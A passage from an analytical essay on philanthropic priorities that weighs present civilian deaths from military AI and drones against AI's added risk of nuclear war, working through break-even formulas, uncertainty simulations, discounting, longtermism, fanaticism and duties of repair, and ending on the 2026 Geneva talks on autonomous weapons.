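| Expected deaths from the baseline risk (*pM*) | 400 million | 1 million |
| Break-even *r* | 0.0075% | 60% |

With the inputs that favour catastrophe, AI only has to raise the risk of war from 10% to 10.00075%, a change no forecaster could detect. With the inputs that favour present harm, it has to raise the risk from 1% to 1.6%, a 60% increase, which is more than the 40% that seemed a reasonable upper limit for AI's effect. The two relative increases differ by a factor of 8,000 because *H* differs by a factor of 20, *p* by 10 and *M* by 40.

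Anyone who calls the answer obvious therefore has to defend particular inputs, and both sets of inputs above are hard to defend. An *H* of 20,000 is about three times the highest total of civilian deaths that AI could conceivably have contributed to, so it would have to include many deaths in Gaza or many deaths of soldiers. A 10% chance of 4 billion deaths within 30 years is more pessimistic than the forecast by the forecasting tournament's experts, who gave an 8% chance of a war killing a tenth of humanity by 2100.

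The next table uses the low, middle and high cases for nuclear war, converted to 30 years. An *H* of 60 means AI is responsible for about 1% of the documented civilian deaths, and an *H* of 3,000 means it is responsible for about half.

| Baseline case | *p* over 30 years | *M* | Break-even *r* if *H* = 60 | If *H* = 3,000 | If *H* = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5% | 30 million | 0.4% | 20% | 134% |
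| Middle | 7.2% | 300 million | 0.008% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| High | 26% | 5 billion | 0.0001% | 0.007% | 0.05% |

If AI raises the risk by 4%, the central test value, the catastrophe accounts for more expected deaths in seven of the nine combinations. The exceptions are the two higher values of *H* in the low case. This is moderately good evidence for putting catastrophe first on this measure, but it assumes that *r* is positive. If AI prevents as many nuclear mistakes as it causes, *r* is zero and any positive *H* is larger, however many people a war would kill. So even a funder who is sure that *M* is in the billions needs to consider whether AI makes war more likely.

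Expected deaths rise in proportion to *r*, so the estimate should use the average value of *r*. If AI were equally likely to lower the risk by 10% or raise it by 18%, that average would be 4%.

The tables also hold *H* constant for 30 years, which may be wrong because armed forces are still adopting these systems. If *H* started at 1,000 and doubled every ten years, deaths over 30 years would total about 101,000 instead of 30,000, and the break-even *r* would be more than three times as high.

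### Soldiers saved against a higher risk of war

Aguirre and Bogosian made a similar comparison in their exchange over whether autonomous weapons are bad on balance. They weighed soldiers' lives saved now against a greater chance of nuclear war.

Aguirre imagined a war in which *N* soldiers would die, with a probability *Pn* that it or a related war escalates into a nuclear exchange that kills *M* people. Autonomous weapons replace the soldiers, which saves all *N* of them but raises the probability to *Py*. Expected deaths are *N* + *PnM* with human soldiers and *PyM* with machines. Subtracting one from the other gives the extra deaths caused by using machines:

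(*Py* − *Pn*)*M* − *N*

This is zero when the probability rises by *N*/*M*. If *N* is 20,000 soldiers and *M* is a billion nuclear deaths, the break-even rise is one in 50,000, or 0.002 percentage points.

Aguirre printed a different result, (*Py* − *Pn*)(*M* − *N*). That is the correct difference if the same *N* soldiers die in both cases whenever the war stays conventional, but this assumption leaves out the benefit he set out to weigh, the soldiers the machines would save. Because *M* is larger than *N*, the printed formula also gives more expected deaths with the weapons for any rise in the probability. If the rise is one in 100,000, it gives about 10,000 additional deaths, whereas the correct formula gives 10,000 fewer.

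The mistake barely affects his conclusion, because he expected a much larger rise. At 0.1 percentage points, the correct formula gives 980,000 additional deaths and his gives almost exactly a million. His assumption that *N* is tens of thousands at most is a bigger problem. Bogosian's survey of recent wars includes one estimate of 900,000 military deaths in the Iran–Iraq War, although he thought the real number might be a few hundred thousand. With 900,000 soldiers and a billion nuclear deaths, the break-even rise is 0.09 percentage points. That is still small, but it is a large rise for a war between two non-nuclear states to cause, unless the fighting drew in a nuclear power.

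Bogosian estimated the benefit of automation across all wars. He assumed that it would cut the 87,000 deaths a year in conflicts involving states by a quarter, which would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years. Aguirre had put the probability of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at 0.5% to 20%, and the deaths at 1 to 7 billion. On those figures, a 10% relative increase in the probability would cause between about 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. Bogosian conceded that this would outweigh his 650,000, but thought 10% was too pessimistic. He later added that the risk of escalation to nuclear war now seemed to him much more important than some of the direct effects.

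His concession holds over almost all of Aguirre's range, but not at the very bottom, where 500,000 is less than 650,000. The break-even *r* is 0.16% with Bogosian's preferred values of 10% for *p* and 4 billion for *M*, but 3% in the middle baseline case, which is close to the central test value of 4%. The exchange therefore leaves more room for disagreement than its ending suggests.

His estimate of lives saved is also optimistic. If half of the people who die in war are civilians, as he assumed elsewhere, a 25% cut in deaths means sparing half of the soldiers who would have died. Many of the armies and rebel groups in today's wars are poor and may not be able to replace half their troops with machines within 30 years.

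There was also a disagreement about method. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the objection that counting the harm from a risk but not the benefit of taking it produces over-cautious advice, and accepts it only in part. Aguirre's printed formula shows how the objection can apply even to a calculation that mentions a benefit at the start, because the benefit can drop out in the algebra.

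### Multiplying ranges

Aguirre got his range by multiplying the low ends of his two inputs together, then the high ends. As with the guesses about AI's contribution, this exaggerates the uncertainty, because independent inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each input has a 5% chance of lying below its range, the chance that both do is only one in 400.

Bogosian noticed this and multiplied the averages instead, which gave 40 million, nearer the bottom of the range than the top. For independent inputs, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, but he had to assume what the averages were. If *p* is anywhere between 0.5% and 20%, its average could be 10%, or much lower if small values are more likely.

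A distribution makes this assumption explicit by giving each possible value a probability. For quantities that could be wrong by a factor of ten, a common choice is the log-normal distribution, in which a value twice the median is as likely as a value half the median. Treating Aguirre's two ranges as the middle 90% of such distributions, and keeping the 10% relative increase, gives a median of about 8 million expected deaths and an average of about 18 million. The middle 90% of results runs from 1 million to 67 million, a range about a quarter as wide, in proportional terms, as the one he printed.

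The same method works for the whole comparison. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates deaths on both sides, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose *H*, *p* and *M* have log-normal distributions whose middle 90% runs between the values in the first table. The break-even *r* then has a median of about 0.7%, and its middle 90% runs from 0.05% to 9%. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom, instead of 8,000 times.

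If *r* were known to be 4%, the catastrophe would account for more deaths than present harm in about 87% of draws. If there were also a 40% chance that AI had no effect on nuclear risk, that share would fall to 52%. The averages would still differ by more than five to one, at about 1.1 million deaths from the catastrophe and 200,000 from present harm, because a minority of draws with very large wars contributes much of the total. A funder who considered only how often each caused more deaths would judge the two about equal. Whether the averages should decide the matter is disputed.

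The simulation is only as reliable as the ranges put into it, and the inputs may not be independent. Rapid adoption of AI would probably raise both *H* and *r*, which would make the two sides rise and fall together. Hostility between great powers might raise both *p* and *M*, which would make extreme results more common. An analyst can allow for this by sampling related inputs jointly.

Ruhl built his cost-effectiveness model from single estimates and warned readers not to take it literally. For simplicity, he counted any nuclear war that killed between 10% and 95% of humanity as killing 10%. This makes his result conservative, since such a war could kill several times as many people.

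### Deaths, years of life and money

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths gives more weight to the young. Americans have, on average, about 44 years left to live. A child killed at ten who would have lived to 75 loses 65, about one and a half times as many. This matters for a strike like the one on the school in Minab, but if present victims lost 50% more years on average than victims of a nuclear war, the break-even *r* would rise by only 50%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about *M*.

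A count of healthy years lost can also include injuries and illness, by treating a year with a serious disability as part of a year lost. This would raise the present toll, but it would also add radiation sickness, hunger and untreated disease among survivors of a nuclear war, so the effect on the comparison is unclear. Ruhl used a related unit, a year of life weighted by wellbeing, and gave deaths under age five a separate value. This let him compare work on nuclear risk with giving cash to very poor people.

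Expressing deaths in money requires a price for a life. Shulman and Thornley explain how American agencies set one in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the collection *Essays on longtermism* (2025). Economists estimate what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, either by asking them or by looking at the extra pay for dangerous jobs. If the average person would pay $1,180 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 people would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death among them. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

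A price of this kind depends on what people can afford. If each country had its own price, a person killed in Sudan would be valued at much less than an American, so it is a poor unit for comparing these two harms unless the funder uses one price for everyone. Measuring harm in money can also leave out some effects. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the US government warned in its 2023 guidance that an analysis may be an inadequate summary of the effects if it puts a price on only some of them.

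Governments and charities also usually judge value for money by different standards. Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost under $400 billion and reduce the risk of a catastrophe with 5 billion deaths by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, for less than $80,000 each, which is cheap for an agency that values a life at $7 million. But Ruhl assumed that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, saves a life for $3,845. A philanthropist could therefore reasonably turn down a programme that a government ought to fund.

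### Whose lives count

The two harms affect different people. The documented victims of drones and AI-assisted campaigns are mostly in Ukraine, Sudan, Iran and Gaza, while a large nuclear war would kill people in many countries, including rich ones. An American agency that counted only Americans would find *H* close to zero, and perhaps negative if machines kept American troops out of danger, but its *M* could exceed 100 million. A government far from today's wars will therefore tend to put catastrophe first, even if it has the same evidence as a humanitarian organisation that puts present harm first.

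US rules have not settled how far agencies should consider effects on people other than US citizens. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), the 2023 guidance asked agencies that analysed worldwide effects to report those on US citizens and residents separately where practical. A funder could do the same, whatever its views, to show how much of the answer depends on nationality.

Leaving soldiers out of the count also strengthens the case for prioritising catastrophic risks. It could remove a large part of *H*, since front-line drones mainly target soldiers, but it would hardly change *M*, since most victims of a large nuclear war would be civilians.

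### Counting only people alive today

Concern about catastrophe does not require any view about people not yet born. The formula leaves them out, because *M* is the number of people a war would kill. Shulman and Thornley make the same point with a standard cost-benefit analysis for the United States.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in it. Reducing the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, which is still above the $400 billion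 cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. That share is worth $517 billion, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if only these people are counted.

These inputs are deliberately cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are 20 times the cost. The weak point is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which rests on judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds consistent with present evidence. They find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

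The measures also cover engineered pandemics and AI disasters, so the total doesn't show that spending on nuclear risk alone would be worthwhile. According to the chapter, the nuclear measures would cost at most about $10 billion over the decade. By the same method, that would be worth spending if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates the chapter uses, puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5% over a century, or about 0.5% per decade, so the spending would need to remove 0.3% of the risk. If such a war killed 300 million people instead of 5 billion, and Americans were no more likely to die than anyone else, the spending would need to remove 5% of the risk. Removing 0.3% looks easy but removing 5% does not, which is another reason the soot dispute matters.

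### Discounting

Discounting gives less weight to harm that comes later. The usual reasons are that money can earn a return in the meantime and that people prefer benefits sooner. The 2023 US guidance replaced the earlier rates of 3% and 7% with 2%. President Trump then ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 guidance, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, which defends the lower rate.

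If present deaths and nuclear risk are both spread evenly over the 30 years, discounting reduces them by the same proportion and the break-even *r* does not change. If AI's effect on nuclear risk instead starts near zero and grows steadily, more of the catastrophic harm comes late, so the average *r* needed to break even rises by about 11% at a discount rate of 2%, and by 46% at 7%.

The discount rate greatly affects how much later generations count. At 2%, a death 100 years from now counts as about one seventh of a death today, and at 7% it counts as less than one eight-hundredth. If 130 million people were born every year forever, a 2% rate would give all of them together the weight of about 6.5 billion people today, which is less than the present population.

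Someone who rejects a preference for the present might still discount the future because humanity may not survive to enjoy it. With a 1% chance of extinction each year, there is only a 61% chance that anyone will benefit from a project that takes 50 years to produce results. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes that a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient, which weakens their incentive to invest in reducing that risk. The paper offers this as an explanation for why societies spend too little on prevention, and it recommends binding international agreements to counteract the effect.

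### What future generations add

If future people count fully, a war that ended civilisation for good would cost far more than the deaths it caused. Let *q* be the chance that a large nuclear war has this result, and *F* the number of people who would otherwise have lived later. The break-even formula becomes:

*r* = *HT* / (*p*(*M* + *qF*))

Ord puts the risk of a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's potential at about 0.1% over the next century, compared with 5% for full-scale war, so *q* is about one in 50. If *F* is a trillion and *M* is 5 billion, *qF* is 20 billion and the break-even *r* falls to a fifth of its former value. If *F* is 100 trillion, it falls to about one four-hundredth. Present harm from military AI could then outweigh the catastrophic risk only if AI did not make nuclear war more likely.

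Much of the case for longtermism, the view that the long-run future should largely determine what people do now, depends on numbers like these. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) observe that its recent defenders all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the future. But with a 2% discount rate and the steady births assumed above, *qF* is only about 130 million, which adds less than 3% to an *M* of 5 billion. The choice between those two ways of counting affects the answer more than any evidence about military AI could.

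Extinction might also be worse than the number of deaths implies, for reasons that don't depend on an exact *F*. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the system can't recover. That seems right, but the paper goes on to treat the harm as effectively infinite, which doesn't help much in setting priorities. Any action with the slightest chance of preventing extinction would then outweigh every finite benefit, and a funder could not use the size of the harm to choose between two such actions.

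Shulman and Thornley have a similar worry about basing public policy on longtermism. Followed strictly, it would require governments to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should instead count future generations to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, enough in their view to build large refuges where survivors could begin to rebuild civilisation.

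Surveys they cite suggest that this willingness could grow. Only 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but the share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to imagine a much better future. However, respondents didn't have to spend any money to agree with a statement, so these answers are weak evidence of what people would pay.

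Concern for the distant future also changes which catastrophes should get funding. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could eventually recover, so Shulman and Thornley expect a strict longtermist to move some funding from nuclear risk to engineered pandemics and advanced AI. They add that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other disasters, which is a reason not to move too much. A funder who gives future generations great weight may therefore put nuclear war well ahead of present harm from military AI, and still spend less on nuclear risk than someone who counts only people alive today.

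## Objections to deciding by expected deaths

A funder could accept every number in the expected-deaths comparison and still refuse to decide by the totals. Some critics object to how the comparison treats small probabilities and rough guesses. Others think that particular people have claims on help that no total can override. These objections don't all favour prioritising present harm, and several are much stronger when applied to a single small grant than to a government's whole policy.

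### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Philosophers call a way of deciding "fanatical" if any chance of a prize, however small, can justify giving up a guaranteed benefit when the prize is large enough. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who could buy mosquito nets and certainly save one life, or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many happy minds. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. Fanaticism also applies to losses, and this version is the relevant one for nuclear war. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, asks whether people should make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of an extremely bad outcome very slightly.

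Wilkinson finds the positronium result counterintuitive but defends it, partly with an argument that proceeds in small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain. Cutting the chance of success by another millionth seems worthwhile too, if the number of lives again grows enormously. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of success is below one in a million, though each trade seemed like an improvement. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a step where no number of extra lives could make up for a slightly lower chance.

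Wilkinson admits that a critic could accept such a step, but argues that avoiding fanaticism has stranger consequences, such as making today's choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also considers the intuitions against fanaticism indefensible in fully general form. But Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, points out that fanaticism would have people spend all their effort pursuing tiny chances of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. A funder who followed this strictly would support work on autonomous weapons or nuclear war only as a means to something infinite.

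In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because people who always maximise expected utility can end up needlessly poor and close to death. According to Wilkinson, Monton also argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for rare wins to make up for frequent losses. Wilkinson replies that this is less persuasive for moral decisions, because so many people make them that some of their long shots will succeed.

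Monton's proposal needs a threshold, and the philosopher Petra Kosonen lists three in an interview published as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, suggested one in 10,000, which was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Monton's figure is one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people may choose others.

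The risk of a large nuclear war is well above all of these thresholds, at one in 2,000 a year in the low case and one in 400 in the middle case. AI's contribution is closer to them. The central test value of 0.01 percentage points a year is one in 10,000, the same as Buffon's threshold, but over twenty years it adds up to about one in 500.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold therefore depends on the period chosen. Per day, even the whole middle-case risk is only about one in 146,000, just under Condorcet's threshold. But it would be absurd to ignore nuclear war because it is unlikely to start on any particular day. Kosonen makes the same point about a pandemic that begins within a particular hour. Buffon's 56-year-old would also be unwise to ignore his daily risk, which adds up to 3.6% over a year.

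The objection is more serious for a single grant. Suppose a $1 million grant for talks on nuclear AI removes a thousandth of AI's contribution to the risk of war over twenty years, which lowers the chance of a war by one in 500,000. If the war would kill 300 million people, the grant saves 600 lives in expectation, but it almost certainly won't prevent a war. That chance is below both eighteenth-century thresholds, though still far above Monton's.

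Kosonen considers this the strongest argument from small probabilities against working on such risks. She answers it with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth and 100,000 interceptors, each with a one in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Launching all of them would succeed more than 99% of the time, but if each operator ignored chances below Buffon's threshold, nobody would launch. A commenter on *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* objects that donors control only their own choices, so none of their options has the combined chance of success.

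That objection is fair from a small donor who can't influence anyone else. It is weaker from a government or foundation that pays for much of the field, because that funder chooses how many interceptors to launch. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* draws a similar distinction with seat belts. Wearing one is a sensible way to reduce an overall risk, but it doesn't follow that people should make any sacrifice for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit.

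Much of the work on present harm also has only a small chance of success. A grant to a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, for example, will probably not change whether states agree to one. A donor who ignored small chances of success would have to give up many of these grants too, and might end up paying for medical care for people injured by drones instead.

### Estimates that rest on guesses

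A probability of one in 500,000 could be a lottery ticket's known chance of winning or someone's guess. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Estimates of AI's contribution to nuclear risk mostly express this kind of uncertainty.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) that a rough estimate should count for less than a reliable one, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. His example is a beer-ranking website that adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's total, all with the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review then scores only 3.78, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews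 scores 4.88.

Charitable projects don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the spread of possible errors instead. The funder starts with a prior, meaning an expectation formed before seeing the estimate. If *m* is the prior and *s* its standard deviation, and *x* is the estimate and *e* the standard deviation of its error, then for normally distributed values the adjusted estimate is:

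(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

With a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 becomes 5 after adjustment if its error is also 1, but only about 0.1 if its error is 10. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 becomes about 0.01. GiveWell uses this result against "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people if refused. If the uncertainty grows along with the claim, a bigger threat deserves less weight.

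The same formula applies to *r*, the relative increase in nuclear risk due to AI. Suppose a funder initially expects AI to have no effect, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The central test value for *r* is 4%, and a standard deviation of 15 points for its error would be reasonable. The estimate then gets a tenth of the weight, and *r* falls to 0.4%. In the middle baseline case, if military AI causes 3,000 counterfactual deaths a year, the comparison favours catastrophic risk by ten to one when *r* is 4% and breaks even when *r* is 0.4%.

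But the 3,000 deaths from present harm are also only a test value. If the funder's prior for present harm is also zero and the adjustment reduces 3,000 to 300, the comparison again favours preventing catastrophe by ten to one. Adjusting only the nuclear estimate would give present harm an advantage that the evidence does not justify.

Karnofsky also gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. Near misses and forecasters provide some such support for estimates of the baseline risk of nuclear war, whereas estimates of AI's contribution depend mostly on judgement. A funder who takes his argument seriously might therefore prefer measures such as better hotlines, which reduce nuclear risk whether or not AI is involved, to measures that help only if AI is dangerous.

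Toby Ord, replying in the comments, agreed that funders should adjust their estimates. He pointed out that the argument concerns how to calculate expected value and does not show that maximising it is wrong. He also doubted that normal or log-normal distributions suit extreme cases such as Pascal's Mugging.

The shape of the distribution can matter as much as the adjustment. Suppose a typical $1 million grant saves ten lives and that, on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of ten. A funder is comparing nuclear talks with direct aid to victims of present attacks, using invented estimates:

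| | Nuclear talks | Aid to victims |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated lives saved | 1,000 | 50 |
| One standard deviation of error | factor of 100 | factor of 2 |
| Adjusted median | 25 | 44 |
| Adjusted average | 210 | 55 |

Aid now does more good than the talks in the median case, but the talks still save almost four times as many lives on average because they have a small chance of a very large success. Karnofsky's adjustment greatly reduces the advantage of speculative work, but it doesn't always reverse the ranking.

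Shrinking estimates also discourages charities from withholding evidence. GiveWell warns that if donors simply follow the highest estimate, charities have a reason to hide anything that might lower it. This is a problem for unofficial talks between rival governments, which often have to be confidential. A funder can reasonably ask to see evidence of results in private, and give less if there is none.

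### Fear of disaster and distrust of unproven work

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that even after adjusting a probability, people should hesitate more to act on it if they are less sure of the reasoning behind it. Decision theorists call a dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. They distinguish it from risk aversion, which here means giving extra weight to the worst outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

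The two attitudes have opposite effects on a choice between two grants. Suppose one grant will certainly save 100 people from present harm. The other reduces by one in 3 million the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 300 million people, which also saves 100 lives in expectation. Someone who counts only expected deaths would be indifferent between them.

A risk-averse funder would choose the nuclear grant because it improves the worst outcome. One simple way to model this is to square the probability of avoiding war. If that probability is 95% over twenty years, squaring it gives about 90%, so war gets almost twice its normal weight. Reducing the risk slightly also becomes more valuable, so the nuclear grant is now worth the equivalent of 190 lives. The other grant is still worth 100, assuming it saves those people whether or not a war happens.

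But nobody knows exactly how much a grant lowers the chance of war. Suppose the nuclear grant could save anywhere from 0 to 200 lives in expectation. An ambiguity-averse funder might give three quarters of the weight to the pessimistic end and one quarter to the optimistic end, and so value the grant at 50 lives. Talks could also make war more likely. If the range ran from 100 deaths caused to 300 lives saved, the same weighting would give the grant a value of zero.

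A funder with both attitudes would value the nuclear grant in the original example at 95 lives, almost the same as the grant for present harm. Calling a funder "cautious" is therefore too vague. A defence ministry may be most afraid of a disaster, and a charity board of paying for something that doesn't work, so they can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Some donors also want their own money to make a difference. They might accept a slightly higher risk of nuclear war in exchange for near certainty that they had saved someone. This wish is understandable, but it is more about the donor than about the people at risk, who gain nothing from knowing whose money protected them.

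Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, responds to work on risk aversion by Lara Buchak and others. He argues that people may be risk-averse about their own lives, but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. This would remove the extra weight on nuclear war in the example. But many people think it is right to be more careful with other people's lives than with their own.

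Zhao reaches a similar conclusion in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* by considering a long series of decisions. He argues that, across the whole series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the highest expected value. This is convincing for a foundation that makes hundreds of grants for similar work, but less so for nuclear war, because a single large war could end the series before the good and bad results balanced out.

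### Whether small benefits to billions can outweigh large ones

Adding up expected deaths lets a tiny benefit to each of billions of people outweigh a large benefit to a few. Many people reject this in other cases, and would save one child's life before curing any number of headaches. Philosophers who agree with them compare individuals' claims one at a time and ask who has the most to lose.

Johann Frick has defended a version of this approach for policies that involve risk. In his view, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much the policy improves their prospects at the time of the decision. Emma Curran has used the worry about adding up small claims to challenge work on catastrophic risk, which typically improves each person's prospects only slightly.

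Suppose a million people live within range of short-range drones in Ukraine, and the drones kill 900 of them each year. A measure that halved these deaths for a year would save 450 lives and lower each person's risk by about one in 2,200. The $1 million grant for nuclear talks would save 600 lives in expectation, but spread across about 8 billion people, it would lower each person's risk by only one in 13 million. The talks would save more lives in expectation, but each person near the front has a claim about 6,000 times as strong as the average person's claim to the talks.

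Defenders of work on nuclear risk can reply that a war's victims would also be particular people, each of whom would lose as much as a child killed in Minab. It is hard to see why their claims should be weaker just because nobody yet knows their names. Comparing each person's prospects one at a time also has an uncomfortable result in medicine. A vaccine for a million people who each face a one in 10,000 chance of death would save about 100 lives, but a doctor using this method would withhold it to save one known patient from certain death.

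This reply only partly succeeds. The vaccine will almost certainly save about 100 people, while the nuclear grant will almost certainly save no one. Someone can therefore accept that deaths in a nuclear war would matter as much as any others and still think that such a small chance of preventing them creates only a weak claim to funding. The two sides are then disagreeing again about small probabilities.

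The objection is also much weaker for governments that could change the whole risk. In the middle case, the average person has about a one in 11,000 chance each year of dying in a large nuclear war. Halving that risk would reduce the average person's annual chance of death by about one in 21,000, roughly a tenth of the benefit to each person near the front in the drone example. People in cities that are likely targets would gain more than the average, so their claims against the nuclear powers are far from trivial.

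Some work on present harm also fails to help people with strong individual claims. Before the Minab strike, nobody knew that the children at that school would be the victims. A rule requiring officers to check old database entries would have very slightly reduced the risk to each of millions of Iranians. Clearing drones from a road that villagers use every day is much closer to the kind of help this view favours.

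### What states and companies owe their victims

Deciding by expected deaths leaves out two duties, because it counts a death the same whoever caused it. The first is the duty to make amends for wrongs. A person can't refuse to repay a debt because a charity would do more good with the money. Similarly, a government that wrongfully kills civilians owes their families an investigation, an explanation and compensation, even if it could save more lives by spending the money on nuclear safety. The second is the duty not to kill, which most people think is stronger than the duty to prevent deaths that others cause.

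Military AI can make these duties harder to enforce, as the dispute over Minab showed. Acheson points out that nobody can send a machine to prison. Acheson also objects to who bears the harm, because rich countries develop the systems while armies test and use them in the Global South, and governments may also turn them on their own poor through policing and border control.

This description fits Gaza and Iran better than Ukraine, which builds its own military drones. But the people harmed usually have little influence over the systems used against them, even when their government has some. Residents of Minab, for example, had no say in how the Pentagon maintained its database.

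Duties of repair fall mainly on whoever caused the harm. For the Minab strike, that is the United States government, and possibly Palantir if its software contributed. A foundation that had no part in the strike owes the families no repair, although it may still choose to help them obtain justice. It has more reason to help if its endowment holds shares in companies that supply the software, and it can then also put pressure on those companies.

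A responsible government need not take much from other work to meet these duties. If the United States compensated the families of Minab's 157 dead at its transport department's figure of $11.8 million per life, it would cost about $1.9 billion, a small part of the Pentagon's annual spending. Checking targets properly is also a legal duty in every attack, so a government can't present it as an optional project competing with nuclear safety for funds.

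Arguments about justice also apply to nuclear risk. A nuclear war could cause famine in countries that have no nuclear weapons, and their citizens have no vote on whether the United States, Russia or China puts AI into its warning systems. Exposing people to such a risk without their consent may wrong them even if no war happens. But there is nobody to compensate yet, whereas the families in Minab already have a claim. As a matter of justice, states that have caused harm therefore have a special reason to address it first, and nuclear states have a separate duty not to endanger everyone else.

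The table gives the direction in which each objection moves a decision, compared with simply counting expected deaths.

| Objection | Favours | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore tiny probabilities, applied to the risk of war | Neither | The risk is too large to ignore |
| Ignore tiny probabilities, applied to one grant | Present harm, through direct aid | Treaty campaigns are often long shots too |
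| Shrink rough estimates | Present harm, where a programme has proven results | Neither, if the number of deaths due to AI is equally uncertain |
| Give extra weight to the worst outcomes | Catastrophe | None, unless the work has no effect on the risk of war |
| Avoid grants with unknown effects | Present harm, through direct aid | Neither, if both grants are equally unproven |
| Compare individual claims | Present harm, for people in great danger | Much weaker against governments that could cut the whole risk |
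| Repair harm one has caused | Present harm, for responsible states and companies | Neither, for funders who played no part |
| Don't endanger people without their consent | Neither | Applies to current attacks and to nuclear risk |

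## What treaties, dialogues and other measures have achieved

A larger problem deserves more money only if money can reduce it. How much good a grant does depends on the size of the problem, the share of it that a measure would remove, and how much the grant raises the chance that the measure is adopted. If AI's contribution to nuclear risk were ten times as large as present harm, but the share of it that a grant could remove were only one-twentieth as large, the grant would do twice as much good if spent on present harm.

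Some measures are also easier to evaluate than others. A rule that protects civilians should affect casualty figures within a few years. A few years without a large nuclear war would be little evidence that a nuclear hotline works, because the annual chance of such a war is only 1 in 400 in the middle baseline case. Funders of a hotline have to look for intermediate signs, such as whether officers on the other side answer the phone.

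### The treaty talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. Before the November 2026 Review Conference, a group of governmental experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners wanted the conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

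The conference instead gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They are due to recommend its legal form in 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

Russia obstructed the talks from the first day, and the last session ran until almost five in the morning, according to a Guardian account relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*. Russia was not the only obstacle. American diplomats looked for a compromise but hesitated to commit to binding rules. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement, although the same article describes European and NATO states in general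 as open to a protocol. China and Iran were also open to one.

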